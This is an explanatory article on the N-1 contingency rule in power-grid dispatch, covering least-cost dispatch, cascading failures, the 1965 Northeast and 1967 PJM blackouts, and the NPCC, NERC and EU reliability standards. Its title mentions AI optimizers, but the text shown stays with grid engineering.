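# The N-1 security rule in power-grid dispatch: how it works, how it has held up, and what it offers for bounding AI optimizers

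## Least-cost dispatch and why it needs a margin

The N-1 criterion is an operating rule that requires a large power grid to stay within its limits after any single contingency on an agreed list. A contingency is the sudden loss of a component such as a transmission line, a transformer or a generator. N is the number of components in service, so N-1 describes the grid after it loses one. Engineers call a grid "secure" if it can withstand any one of these losses, whether or not it is protected against attackers. North American utilities adopted the rule region by region after the Northeast blackout of 1965. The rule constrains the continuous search for the cheapest way to run the power plants.

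### The cheapest mix of plants

Grid operators first decide which plants to start up, a step called unit commitment. They then set the output of each running plant to meet demand at least cost, which is called economic dispatch. Operators call on plants in order of cost or bid price unless reliability requires otherwise, according to the *Reliability Primer* (2024) by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of interstate power.

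A plant's incremental cost is the fuel cost of one more megawatt-hour at its present output, and it usually rises as the plant produces more. In the cheapest dispatch, all running plants that are not at a limit have the same incremental cost. If one plant could make its next megawatt-hour for $13.80 while another spends $14.40 on its last, moving one megawatt of output from the second to the first would save 60 cents an hour. Operators can keep saving money this way until the two costs are equal.

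In *Economic Dispatch Examples*, a lecture at Texas A&M University, Birchfield (2026) works this out for two plants. Plant 1 can produce between 10 and 200 megawatts (MW), and producing P₁ MW costs 5500 + 14P₁ + 0.002P₁² dollars an hour. Plant 2 can produce between 50 and 500 MW, at a cost of 2000 + 12P₂ + 0.004P₂² dollars an hour. Differentiating gives incremental costs of 14 + 0.004P₁ and 12 + 0.008P₂. If demand is 325 MW, these are equal when plant 1 produces 50 MW and plant 2 produces 275 MW, at $14.20 per megawatt-hour. If demand is 400 MW, they are equal when plant 1 produces 100 MW and plant 2 produces 300 MW, at $14.40 per megawatt-hour.

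At a demand of 570 MW, equal incremental costs would require 213 MW from plant 1, which can make only 200 MW. Plant 1 therefore runs at its maximum, with an incremental cost of $14.80, and plant 2 makes the other 370 MW at an incremental cost of $14.96. Although the two costs differ, this is still the cheapest dispatch available, because plant 1 cannot produce more. A demand of 750 MW cannot be met, because the two plants together can make only 700 MW.

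For larger fleets, a computer can search for the common incremental cost directly. Birchfield (2026), in *Power System Economic Modeling*, does this for three plants meeting 1,000 MW of demand. At a trial value of $20, the plants would together produce 670 MW too little, and at $30 they would produce 1,230 MW too much. The program tries the midpoint, keeps whichever half of the range contains the answer, and repeats. It ends at $23.53, with outputs of 426, 353 and 221 MW.

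The problem in this form includes fuel costs, plant limits and one equation, which sets total generation equal to demand plus losses, but it leaves out the transmission lines. In *Contingency Analysis, Economic Dispatch*, Overbye (2025) tells his students that a more general calculation, optimal power flow, has mostly replaced it for this kind of work. Optimal power flow includes the network, where the problems with least-cost dispatch arise.

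### What the grid can bear

Generators must produce electricity at the instant someone uses it, because grids can store only a little (batteries are growing fast, but from a small base). When generation falls short of demand, the spinning generators slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its nominal 60 hertz (cycles per second). The National Academies' *The Electric Power System Today* puts the usual band at 59.98 to 60.02 hertz. Large deviations can damage turbine blades. If the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to keep the whole system from collapsing, a last resort called load shedding.

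When a big plant fails, the rotating mass of the other generators briefly resists the drop in frequency. Within a fraction of a second, before any operator can act, devices called governors admit more steam to those generators' turbines. In FERC's example, the loss of a large generator in Kentucky lowers the frequency from Miami to Toronto, and generators all over the eastern grid raise their output a little. They can do this only if they are running below full output, so operators keep operating reserves, which are generating capability above what demand requires. Fuel cost alone gives no reason to hold reserves, so the requirement has to be added to the dispatch problem separately. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) lists reserves among the constraints of its dispatch model, alongside contingencies and network security.

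Operators have even less control over the route the power takes. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains, devices that would steer alternating current are too expensive for general use. Power divides among all the connected paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, or opposition to alternating current. If two paths join a plant to a city and one has twice the impedance of the other, the higher-impedance path carries a third of the power and the other carries two thirds. When a generating company sells power to a distant buyer, the power spreads over nearly every line in the interconnected grid, including lines whose owners have no part in the sale.

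The main way operators can reduce the load on a line is to change how much each generator produces. These output levels, called the dispatch, therefore determine both the fuel bill and the load on every line.

Each line can carry only a limited current. Current heats the metal, the metal expands, and the line sags. If it sags close enough to a tree, the current arcs across and causes a short circuit. A line therefore has a normal rating, the load it may carry indefinitely, and usually a higher emergency rating, the load it may carry for a limited time (FERC mentions two and four hours). The gap between them can be narrow. For the Sammis-Star line in Ohio, which contributed to the 2003 blackout, a neighbouring utility and the regional coordinators used a normal rating of 950 megavolt-amperes and an emergency rating of 1,076, or 13 percent more.

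Besides heat, voltage and generator stability limit how much power lines can carry. Motors and transformers need reactive power, which sustains their magnetic fields but does no useful work itself. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, and heavily loaded lines consume a lot of it. When the local supply runs short, voltage falls, and in extreme cases it collapses. Generators must also turn in step with one another, and a fault on a heavily loaded network can throw some of them out of step. Operators express these stability limits, like the thermal ones, as the maximum power that lines may transfer. On some routes, the stability limit is lower than the thermal limit.

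Protective relays handle the quickest trouble. A relay at the end of a line measures current and voltage. A short circuit produces high current and low voltage, and the relay then opens, or "trips", the circuit breakers that isolate the line. This can take less than a tenth of a second. The most common type on transmission lines, the impedance relay, responds to the ratio of voltage to current. It has three zones of reach:

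- The first covers 80 percent of the line and acts at once.
- The second covers the whole line and slightly more, after a short delay.
- The third extends well beyond the line and acts more slowly still, as a backup for other relays.

The arrangement works well for isolated faults. On a badly stressed grid, however, a healthy line can also carry high current at low voltage, giving the relay the same measurement as a distant fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that many of the key lines lost in 2003 tripped on overload in this way, through the third zone or a second zone with similar settings.

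### How one lost line becomes a cascade

Birchfield's two plants can show how a cost minimizer behaves under these limits. The costs are his, but the transmission lines are invented for illustration. Plant 1 is in a city that uses 325 MW. Plant 2 is far away and supplies the city through three identical lines, each with a normal rating of 80 MW and an emergency rating of 95 MW. Losses are ignored.

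On fuel cost alone, plant 2 would generate 275 MW and each line would carry about 92 MW, which exceeds the normal rating of 80 MW. The cheapest dispatch within the ratings has plant 2 at 240 MW and plant 1 at 85 MW, and it loads every line to exactly 80 MW. The next megawatt-hour would cost $13.92 at plant 2 and $14.34 in the city, so sending one more megawatt over the lines would save 42 cents an hour, and only the rating prevents it. If the owner raised the rating to 85 MW, the cheapest dispatch would load every line to 85 MW, with plant 2 at 255 MW.

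When a line limits how much cheap power can reach the people who use it, least-cost dispatch loads the line to whatever limit has been set, because the calculation counts spare capacity there only as lost savings. Grids have many such lines, partly by design. The National Academies recount that utilities often found it cheaper to build large plants near their fuel, on inexpensive rural land, than to haul the fuel to the cities. The power then had to reach the cities over transmission lines.

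Suppose every line and both plants are within their normal limits when lightning strikes one of the three lines and its relay disconnects it. Plant 2 is still producing 240 MW, so within moments the two remaining lines carry 120 MW each, 26 percent above their emergency rating. They heat up and sag. One of them then disconnects, either because it touches a tree or because its relay trips on the overload. The last line now carries 240 MW, three times its normal rating, and trips too. The city is left with 85 MW of generation for 325 MW of demand. Unless load shedding disconnects most of the customers almost at once, the frequency falls until plant 1's protection system shuts it down. Plant 2 can no longer deliver its power, so it speeds up and trips as well.

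This is a cascade, a chain of outages in which each loss overloads or disconnects further components. A real grid has many more paths, which usually helps because each picks up a smaller share of the lost flow. But if the neighbouring lines were already near their limits, more paths also give the outages more places to spread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes a cascade as something that people cannot stop once it has begun. The widespread phase of the 2003 cascade lasted about seven minutes, and by its end the grid had lost more than 508 generating units. Any protection against a cascade must therefore be in place before the first line fails.

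### Preventive and corrective security

The N-1 criterion also requires that if any one of the three lines fails, the other two carry no more than 95 MW each. Plant 2 may therefore produce at most 190 MW, and plant 1 makes the remaining 135. With all three lines working, each carries about 63 MW, which leaves a margin of about 17 MW below its normal rating. This margin costs $36 an hour on a bill of about $11,800, but that figure depends entirely on the invented lines and doesn't indicate costs on a real grid. The example also leaves out the loss of plant 2 itself, for which the city would need reserves from somewhere else.

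A dispatch has preventive security if it stays safe after a failure without further action, and corrective security if it stays safe provided a planned action follows in time. The strictest preventive dispatch here would hold plant 2 to 160 MW, which two lines could carry indefinitely at their normal ratings. The 190 MW dispatch is slightly less secure because it leaves the surviving lines at their emergency rating, and someone has to reduce the flow by 30 MW before the time limit for that rating expires.

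North American practice is mixed in this way, although the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calls it operating in a "preventive mode". The grid must stay within its emergency ratings after the first failure, generally without anyone intervening. Operators then have at most 30 minutes to return it to normal limits and prepare it for the next failure.

A fully corrective scheme would leave plant 2 at 240 MW and save the $36. When a line failed, a prearranged signal would cut plant 2 by 50 MW and raise plant 1 by the same amount. This gets more use out of the same wires, which is attractive where lines are scarce. Unlike the preventive dispatch, however, it is safe only if the signal arrives, plant 1 can quickly raise its output by 50 MW, and the two surviving lines can carry 120 MW each in the meantime without sagging into anything or tripping. Overbye asks his students how much time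 any study of failures assumes for control actions afterwards. An operator who has to notice the loss and telephone a plant needs minutes, whereas a relay can open a breaker in less than a tenth of a second.

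## How the rule arose after the 1965 blackout

On the evening of 9 November 1965, relays in Ontario disconnected five transmission lines in less than three seconds. Twelve minutes later, most of southern New York and New England had no power. The Federal Power Commission (1965), the US regulator that FERC later replaced, estimated that the failure affected 30 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for more than half a day.

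Before the 1965 blackout, the region's utilities had linked their grids without agreeing on which failures the combined grid had to survive. They agreed on a list within two years of the blackout, although planners had been testing for single failures well before it.

### Five lines out of Niagara

The five 230-kilovolt (kV) lines ran north to the Toronto area from the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River. At 5:16:11 p.m., a backup relay opened the breaker on one of them, although the line had no fault. Its load shifted to the other four and pushed them past the level at which their own relays would trip. The last of the five opened less than 2.7 seconds after the first.

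About 1,500 MW had been flowing to Toronto from Beck and from a New York State plant across the river. That power surged south and east into New York, and the generators at Niagara sped up and fell out of step with the rest of the grid. Half a second after the last Toronto line opened, the other tie between Ontario and New York tripped. Less than half a second later, the two main lines across upstate New York tripped. Within four seconds after the first relay operated, the region had split into four islands, except for Maine and part of New Hampshire, which kept their power.

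Ontario's island was badly short of generation. The island around Niagara had far too much, so its frequency rose and its steam plants shut down to protect their turbine blades. The largest island included New York City and most of New England, and its upstate end was short by about 1,100 MW.

In theory, the largest island could have covered this. Generators already running in New England and around New York City had about 1,650 MW of unused capacity, but most of it was in steam plants, which need minutes to raise their output. Consolidated Edison, the New York City utility, had about 1,100 MW of reserve on 47 steam units. Roughly 350 MW of that was in a single machine, which increased its output by 110 MW before the system collapsed. As the frequency fell, the pumps serving the boilers also slowed, which cut output further.

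Consolidated Edison's operator could have cut the ties to the north or disconnected some customers. Under a 1964 North American operating guide, operators were to keep systems connected if at all possible, but they could open an overloaded tie that endangered equipment. Nobody had specified a frequency at which operators should disconnect from neighbouring systems, and the operator made no clear-cut decision in the time available.

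### A limit the operators did not know

Investigators needed six days to find where the blackout began, because no equipment had broken. They worked backwards from recordings of frequency and power flow, and on the morning of 15 November they found that only a sudden reversal of flow at Niagara fitted the pattern.

Ontario Hydro, the provincial utility, had installed the relay in 1951 as a backup to the line's main protection. In 1956 a breaker failed to open during a fault and Beck lost all its generation. The utility reviewed its backup protection and in January 1963 modified the relays to cover more kinds of failure, including faults beyond the next switching point. To detect faults that far away, each relay had to operate at about 375 MW, well below what the line could carry. The lines carried much less than that in 1963, so the setting did no harm.

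By November 1965, breakdowns at a new steam plant had increased Ontario's imports from the United States, and winter demand was growing. The average flow on the first line to trip had reached 356 MW, 5 percent below its relay's 375 MW setting, and an ordinary fluctuation was enough to raise the flow to that level. Ontario Hydro's officials told the Federal Power Commission that the system's operators had not known about the setting.

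Accounts differ on what to blame, but the operators' ignorance seems a more basic fault than the relay setting. Ontario Hydro had deliberately chosen 375 MW for a sound reason. The flow had since grown to meet that setting, and the people who controlled the flow could not see that. *Learning from the Big Blackouts*, James Chiles's magazine history in Invention & Technology from about twenty years later, lists "a wrong relay setting" among the ordinary events that can black out a region, and Ontario Hydro did raise the settings within days. However, any fixed setting can become dangerous as loads grow. The Commission recommended frequent reviews of relay settings as circumstances changed.

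The N-1 criterion might not have prevented the blackout. Suppose the five lines shared the load equally, at 356 MW each. If one opened, the other four would carry 445 MW each, so with the relays set at 375 MW the grid could not survive the loss of any one line. To meet the criterion, operators would have had to hold each line to 300 MW. But an operator who used the line's own capacity as the limit, which was considerably above 375 MW, might have done the same calculation and found nothing wrong. The criterion works only if operators use the true limits, including those that protection engineers have set for their own purposes.

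### What planners tested before 1965

Utilities already checked their plans against the loss of equipment. The Federal Power Commission describes the usual procedure in an appendix to its report. Planners projected future demand, simulated the grid on a digital computer, and tested whether it would still work with equipment out of service. The program ran most of these tests automatically and reported the weak points. Planners then added more severe incidents that still seemed credible.

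A separate and much harder set of simulations covered short circuits and sudden losses of lines or generators. No program of the time could follow a disturbance through to a new steady state. Planners usually studied only the first second and the eventual steady state because they believed any weakness would show up in one or the other. New York City's system collapsed between those two points, over several minutes while governors and boilers were still adjusting.

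Many grids had survived large losses. In January 1964, wind blew sheet metal into a substation in Kentucky and cut off a plant that was producing 1,250 MW, nearly as much as the flow that reversed at Niagara. The frequency dipped by 0.05 hertz, and only a small industrial load at the site lost service. In April 1965, tornadoes took out 28 high-voltage lines of the American Electric Power system, which lost no load outside the storm area.

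In the Northeast, each plant's preparation depended on which failures its designers had thought credible. At the St. Lawrence plant in New York, the designers had planned for a break in the transmission lines and arranged for some generators to trip if one occurred. On 9 November, 5 of the plant's 16 generators tripped as planned, and the rest went on supplying the aluminium works and other large customers nearby. At Niagara, nobody had anticipated the simultaneous loss of all five lines to the north. Five independent failures would have been very unlikely, but the loss of one line was enough to trip the other four, and testing that single outage with the actual relay settings would have shown this.

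Operators had less guidance than planners. The 1964 guide advised utilities to consider, when they arranged to buy power, that an outage might overload ties that were already heavily loaded, but it set no limit on how heavily they could load a tie beforehand. Individual companies may well have left spare capacity on their ties by habit. The criteria that followed the blackout were new mainly because neighbouring companies wrote down a shared list of failures and applied it to daily operation as well as to the design of future lines.

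### A second blackout and the written criteria

The Federal Power Commission could not impose a list of this kind. It had no specific responsibility for the reliability of the interstate grid, and the only power plants it licensed were hydroelectric. In its first report, less than a month after the blackout, it could therefore only advise utilities to set up joint planning and operating groups, test their grids against harsher assumptions, and give security heavy weight where it conflicted with economy. The Commission also stated the goal of a fully coordinated system as "maximum economy consistent with the standard of reliable service", which is close to a constrained optimization problem stated in words.

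When the Commission questioned the utilities four days after the blackout, most saw no need to change the design or operation of their systems until further studies were complete. Meanwhile, the industry argued about whether ties between utilities should be weak or strong. Advocates of weak ties pointed out that the blackout had stopped at Maine, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, where connections to the blacked-out area were weak and had opened at once. Advocates of strong ties answered that protective equipment could open strong ties too, and that until it did, those ties made any one utility less likely to collapse. Chiles reports in Invention & Technology that the investigators favoured more and stronger connections.

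On 5 June 1967 a second large blackout hit an area that the 1965 blackout had missed. According to testimony and press releases in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Mid-Atlantic Power Failure of June 5, 1967* (1967), the record of a hearing that began the next day, the failure began on a 230 kV line in southeastern Pennsylvania. The new Muddy Run pumped-storage plant had put two more generating units into service the week before, and the line's load had reached 600 MW, more than it had ever carried. The line heated up, sagged towards a distribution line crossing beneath it, and short-circuited.

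The control system at Muddy Run then shut down the plant, which was producing 440 MW. The owners had chosen this as a temporary arrangement until a new 500 kV line opened, which was probably about a week away. Two more large plants went offline within minutes, and the failure spread across parts of four states, affecting some 13 million people and lasting almost ten hours in places. Only one of the twelve companies in the Pennsylvania-New Jersey-Maryland power pool (PJM) had equipment that could automatically disconnect a large share of its customers.

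Lee White, the Commission's chairman, told the senators that a system should normally be able to lose one station without being thrown out of balance. His chief engineer added that PJM had lost some 150 generating units over ten years without cutting off any customers, but none of those units had been larger than about 300 or 400 MW. The loss of Muddy Run was larger than any of those losses.

The blackout was awkward for the Commission, which had argued in 1965 that a failure was unlikely to cascade through a fully coordinated pool. PJM came close to being one, since its members had handed daily operation to shared dispatchers. White answered that the ties to the surrounding grids had been too weak. He may have been right, but new lines take years to build. A limit on daily operation could have held down Muddy Run's output for the remaining days until the 500 kV line was ready.

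On 8 June the Commission sent Congress a draft Electric Power Reliability Act, which would have created regional planning councils and let the Commission set planning and operating standards. The Commission published its final report on the Northeast failure that summer. Congress did not pass the bill, and the industry organized itself instead. Utilities in New York, New England and Ontario had formed the Northeast Power Coordinating Council after the 1965 blackout, and on 20 September 1967 the Council adopted criteria that named the failures its members' grids had to withstand. On 1 June 1968 the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC, later the North American Electric Reliability Corporation) to coordinate such regional bodies across the country.

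Automatic load shedding spread at the same time, as a defence against failures that no list would cover. Joseph Swidler, who chaired the Commission in 1965, recalled that the control-room tradition had been to "never forsake load until the ship goes down". According to Invention & Technology, all the major northeastern utilities could shed load automatically within two years of the blackout.

### Minimum cost at a chosen level of reliability

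Tomas Dy Liacco, an engineer at the Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company, had already begun to treat the same problem as one of automatic control. The company approved the research project in 1964, so the 1965 Northeast blackout cannot have prompted it. The company was concerned that larger plants, higher voltages and more interconnections were producing decisions too complex for its operators or its existing automatic devices.

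Dy Liacco (1967), in *The Adaptive Reliability Control System*, divides the operation of a grid into three states, each with its own objective:

- **Preventive.** All customers have power at standard frequency and the desired voltage. The objective is to continue this indefinitely at minimum cost.
- **Emergency.** Some component has exceeded its emergency rating, voltage or frequency is falling too far, or generators are losing step with one another. The objective is to relieve the trouble while serving as much demand as possible, and cost becomes secondary.
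- **Restorative.** Some customers have lost service. The objective is to reconnect all of them safely in the shortest time.

Engineers usually called the preventive state "normal". He renamed it to stress that operators have to guard against the next failure even when nothing is wrong. (The name refers to a condition of the grid, while preventive security, as defined earlier, is a kind of margin.)

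In the preventive state, the controller minimizes operating cost "at a desired level of service reliability". No component may exceed its safe thermal limit, and the grid must remain stable under minor or routine disturbances. The controller does not weigh added risk against fuel savings. Dy Liacco remarks that engineers had no good technique for comparing the price of new transmission equipment with the resulting reduction in risk. This may be one reason to fix the level of reliability in advance.

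The phrase "minor or routine" is the weak point because it leaves open which disturbances the grid must survive. He expected sound engineering design to handle most of this. The Northeast council's list of September 1967 was more definite, and some years later programs included such a list in the cost calculation itself.

He also argued against giving the whole job to one central controller, because the problem was too large to solve at a single level and the measurements and communications would have cost too much. Even without these obstacles, he thought it unwise to let the protection of the entire grid depend on one scheme. In his design, devices that are mostly local act immediately on simple logic, while a central computer optimizes more slowly using an approximate model. Human operators use calculations to adjust the settings of both as conditions change, which the Beck relays had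 needed between 1963 and 1965.

Dy Liacco is inconsistent about how much the strategy could achieve. He writes that emergencies would still occur, because some preventive actions would be too expensive and some events would be completely unforeseen. But he also claims that the strategy guarantees control actions good enough to rule out any major shutdown. The caveats have held up better than the guarantee, and the 2003 blackout reached Cleveland itself.

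### From voluntary to enforceable rules

NERC could publish criteria, but it had no power to fine a utility that ignored them. Compliance relied on professional pressure and self-interest, since a utility that loaded its lines too heavily could black out its neighbours and itself. Compliance was also easier because most utilities were regional monopolies and could recover the cost of cautious dispatch from their customers.

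By the 1980s, trade was putting pressure on this arrangement. Utilities that depended on expensive oil were buying cheaper coal and hydroelectric power from far away, which kept transmission lines heavily loaded much of the time. NERC warned that this was making the grid more vulnerable. Engineers in the West had built complicated protective schemes to load lines right up to their limits. The complexity itself had raised the chance of a malfunction, according to NERC's report, which Chiles quotes in Invention & Technology.

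The conflict worsened in the 1990s, when federal rules opened transmission lines to rival sellers and companies that had helped one another began competing for customers. A company that kept a line below its limit to protect the wider grid might lose sales to one that did not. By the end of the decade, NERC was asking for legislation to make its standards enforceable.

Congress acted after the 2003 blackout, when the first recommendation of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 provided for a single reliability organization supervised by FERC, and FERC certified NERC for the role in July 2006. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Under the 2005 act, NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them or sends them back,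 whereas the 1967 bill would have let the federal regulator write them.

In continental Europe, the association of grid operators had long only recommended N-1 to its members. In 2005 an agreement among the members made the association's operating handbook, including N-1, contractually binding. A 2017 European Union regulation then made the criterion law.

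## What the rule requires

The full N-1 criterion has three parts: a list of failures, limits the grid must meet after each of them, and a deadline for preparing the grid for the next one. The criteria the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC) adopted in September 1967 contain all three. The Council revised them seven times, and the last edition is NPCC's *Basic Criteria for Design and Operation Of Interconnected Power Systems* (2004), known as Document A-2.

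Under A-2, no failure on the list may cause the loss of a major portion of the grid or split the grid unintentionally. Small portions, such as an area at the end of a single line, may lose power as long as the rest of the grid stays reliable.

### The list of failures

Most of the listed failures start with a short circuit, called a fault. A power line carries alternating current on three conductors, or phases. A fault that joins all three usually disturbs the grid most, but a fault from one phase to the ground is far more common. The list also covers bus sections, the metal bars inside a substation that connect several lines.

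| Event in A-2 | What the grid may lose |
| --- | --- |
| (a) A three-phase fault on a generator, line, transformer or bus section, with relays and breakers working at normal speed | That element |
| (b) Phase-to-ground faults on two adjacent lines that share towers | Both lines |
| (c) A phase-to-ground fault on a line, transformer or bus section that the breakers are slow to isolate | That element, and others that backup protection disconnects |
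| (d) The loss of any element without a fault | That element |
| (e) A phase-to-ground fault on a circuit breaker | The elements on both sides of the breaker |
| (f) The loss of both poles of a direct-current link | The whole link |
| (g) After a loss without a fault or a phase-to-ground fault, a breaker that fails to open when a special protection system signals it | The first element, and others that must disconnect because the breaker stayed closed |

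A special protection system is an automatic scheme that takes a prearranged action after a failure, such as cutting the output of a distant plant. The 1 in N-1 refers to a single event, and five of the seven events, all except (a) and (d), can remove more than one element.

The list pairs severe faults with working protection and milder faults with malfunctioning protection. If a three-phase fault coincides with a slow breaker, A-2 classes the event as an extreme contingency, which planners must study but the grid does not have to withstand. In 2009 the Council turned A-2 into Directory #1. NPCC's *Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 1* (2024) likewise explains that members test circuit breakers only for phase-to-ground faults because a three-phase fault inside a breaker is extremely unlikely. Engineers considered probability when they drew up the list, but operators protect against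 every event on it equally.

### Failures excluded as an acceptable risk

Members may ignore event (b), the loss of both lines, if the lines share towers only where they enter or leave a station, and for no more than five towers at each station. NPCC calls this "an acceptable risk" without putting a number on it, probably because lightning has few chances to hit both lines along such a short stretch. But losing both lines there would do as much damage as losing them anywhere else, and under the exemption nobody has to keep flows low enough for the grid to survive it.

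Members can ask for other exemptions from event (b), and NPCC's *Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 1* (2015) sets out the procedure. The applicant describes how and where the lines run, assesses the consequences of losing both, and supplies their outage history or, for planned lines, an estimate based on similar ones. Four task forces review the request, and the Council's Reliability Coordinating Committee decides. The committee considers both likelihood and consequences, but the procedure sets no threshold for either, so in practice the committee judges what risk is acceptable.

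In the 2024 revision, NPCC replaced the five-tower limit with a limit on length. Members may now ignore the double loss if the lines share structures for a total of one mile or less. Length is a better measure of exposure because the distance between towers varies.

### The limits before and after a failure

Before any failure, the load on each piece of equipment must be within its normal rating, and voltages must be within normal limits. After any listed failure, loads and voltages must be within their emergency limits. The grid must remain stable throughout. Members must show this twice for each fault, once with the main group of relays clearing it and once with a second group.

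After any of the five events that can remove several elements, a member area may allow higher flows than it would after (a) or (d), provided it has written procedures for reducing them and the equipment can carry them until they are reduced. Neighbouring areas must agree beforehand if the higher flows would reach them.

The requirements also loosen when power is short. If operators cannot supply all their firm customers within the normal limits, they may load lines up to the emergency ratings before anything has failed, and the list shrinks to events (a) and (d), so they no longer have to protect against multiple losses. The 2024 revision also drops three-phase faults on bus sections. If the grid still could not survive one of the remaining events, operators must disconnect customers in advance rather than give up protection against a single loss.

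Some failures become much more likely in severe weather, so NPCC asks operators to consider running the grid more conservatively than the list requires. Operators only have to consider this, and A-2 does not specify how much more conservative they should be.

### Thirty minutes to recover

As soon as a failure occurs, operators must assess the grid and prepare it for the next one, as quickly as possible and always within 30 minutes. They start by changing generator output and adjusting direct-current links and phase angle regulators (devices that can shift flow from one line to another). If that is not enough, they may have to reduce voltage or disconnect customers.

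The invented city with three lines shows how demanding this can be. Plant 2 was sending 190 MW under the N-1 dispatch when one line failed. Cutting the plant's output to 160 MW brings the other two lines back to their normal rating. But if a second line then failed, the third would carry all 160 MW, far above its 95 MW emergency rating. To prepare for that, operators must cut plant 2 to 95 MW. Plant 1 can produce at most 200 MW, which leaves the city 30 MW short of its 325 MW demand.

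Unless a neighbouring grid can supply the difference, operators must disconnect 30 MW of customers within half an hour, even though both remaining lines are working and neither is overloaded. A-2 would let them wait until a second line fails only if other measures could keep the last line within its emergency rating in the meantime. In this case, no measure could do that without an automatic scheme to cut plant 2.

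The 30-minute rule mainly limits how long the grid is exposed to a second failure. Equipment could often tolerate a longer deadline, since emergency ratings may last two or four hours. If listed failures occur independently and average one a day, the chance of another within 30 minutes of the first is about 2 percent. In an ice storm, the chance would be much higher because ice weighs down every line in the area at once.

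### Two failures: N-1-1 and N-2

Engineers write N-1-1 for two failures with time to adjust the grid in between, and N-2 for two failures at once. In daily operation, the 30-minute rule covers N-1-1. If operators finish adjusting the grid before the second failure, the grid is ready for it.

Planners must ensure that operators can do this. Under A-2, they assume that the grid has lost a critical element and that operators have readjusted the grid using reserves available within ten minutes. The grid must then withstand the whole list again while serving the forecast demand. The invented city fails this test because it has to disconnect customers, so it needs a fourth line or more generation of its own.

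Requiring a grid to withstand the loss of any two components (N-2) would be much harder. A grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 single losses but 499,500 pairs, and keeping enough margin for the worst pair could leave much of its capacity unused. The rules instead cover pairs that could plausibly fail together, such as two lines on the same towers. The loss of several components for one shared reason is called a common-cause failure.

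### The North American rules in 2026

NERC's standard *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* (TPL-001-5.1) governs planning across North America. It took effect on 1 July 2023, and ITC Holdings (2025), a US owner of transmission lines, based its planning criteria on it in July 2025.

NERC sorts events into eight categories, from P0, in which nothing has failed, to P7, in which two lines on a shared structure or both poles of a direct-current link fail. In every category the grid must remain stable, without a cascade, and equipment must stay within its ratings. The categories differ mainly in whether planners may count on disconnecting customers to achieve this:

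- Customers whose supply ran through the failed equipment may lose power in any category except P0.
- After the loss of a single generator, line or transformer, planners generally may not rely on disconnecting anyone else.
- If a breaker sticks while it is clearing a fault, they generally may not do so on equipment above 300 kV, but they may at lower voltages.
- If two lines fail, either one after the other or together on a shared structure, they may do so at any voltage.

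When a study shows that the grid would miss these requirements, the planner must produce a plan to correct the problem. Plans for category P5, in which part of a protection system fails and has no backup, follow a separate timetable, according to *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (Ianni, 2024).

NERC also requires planners to simulate the automatic trips that would follow each failure, including trips of lines carrying more than their relays allow. Such a simulation could have exposed the relay settings at Beck in 1965.

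NERC's system operating limits are the thermal, voltage and stability limits that operators must respect in daily operation, before and after a contingency. Some of them are also interconnection reliability operating limits, meaning that exceeding them could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages. Operators must end any violation of these stricter limits within a set time of at most 30 minutes. Limits that protect only local equipment or customers are not in this group.

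Utilities in the Northeast must also meet the regional criteria of the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), which are stricter in places. NPCC requires that, after one loss and a readjustment, the grid can survive the loss of two lines on the same towers. NERC's equivalent test requires it to survive only one more single loss. According to the *Summary of NPCC Regional Reliability Reference Directory # 1* (2024) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, NPCC's members approved the directory's latest revision on 2 July 2024. NPCC must update the directory at least every three years, so the next revision is due by mid-2027.

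### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), known as the System Operation Guideline, defines the criterion as the rule that, after a contingency, the elements still in operation can cope with the new situation without breaking security limits. The Commission distinguishes three kinds of contingency:

- An **ordinary contingency** is the loss of a single branch or injection, such as one line or one generator.
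- An **exceptional contingency** is the simultaneous loss of several elements with a common cause.
- An **out-of-range contingency** is the simultaneous loss of several elements without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the one for which operators size their fastest reserves.

The grid is in its "normal state" if it is within its limits now and would be within them after any contingency on the operator's list, once the operator has used the available remedial actions. The grid therefore still counts as normal if a failure would overload a line but the operator has an adequate response ready, an approach called corrective security. If no available response would be enough, the grid is in the "alert state", even though nothing has failed yet.

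Probability has a more formal role here than in A-2. The EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) has approved a methodology for classifying contingencies and drawing up the list. The methodology deals separately with conditions that make a contingency more likely and with exceptional contingencies that could do serious harm in a neighbouring operator's area. The loss of two lines can therefore be on the list during a storm, whereas A-2 leaves that decision to the operators' judgement.

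The 15 March 2021 version of the regulation was still in force in late July 2026. ACER's *Amended SO Regulation* (2025) proposed changes, but they had not become law by then.

### Reserves for the largest loss

When a generator fails, the grid needs replacement power and lines that can carry it. Operators apply the idea behind N-1 to both. For power, they hold enough reserve to cover the largest sudden loss they consider credible.

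In the European regulation, this loss is called the reference incident. It is the largest sudden gap between generation and demand that operators take into account when they size the reserves that act first. For continental Europe, the figure is 3,000 MW.

In the invented city, the largest possible loss is plant 2, which produces 190 MW under the N-1 dispatch. Plant 1 is producing 135 MW and can add only 65 MW, so the other 125 MW must come from somewhere else. Running plant 2 at a lower output would reduce the reserve the city needs, which gives operators another reason to limit the output of a large, cheap plant.

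### What the rule leaves out

Operators give every event on the list the same protection, whatever its probability. A line over a stormy ridge may trip ten times a year and a sheltered line once in ten years, but the dispatch must always allow for the loss of either one. If the sheltered line limits the flow of cheap power, customers pay all year for protection against a rare event.

NPCC sets a fixed list of failures that the network must survive, but in the same document it sets a probabilistic standard for generating capacity. Each area must have enough plants that a shortage forces it to disconnect customers on no more than 0.1 days a year on average, or one day in ten years, and it must calculate this from the probabilities of plant outages and high demand. One likely reason for the difference is that plants break down often and mostly independently, which makes the odds of a shortage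 easier to estimate than those of a cascade.

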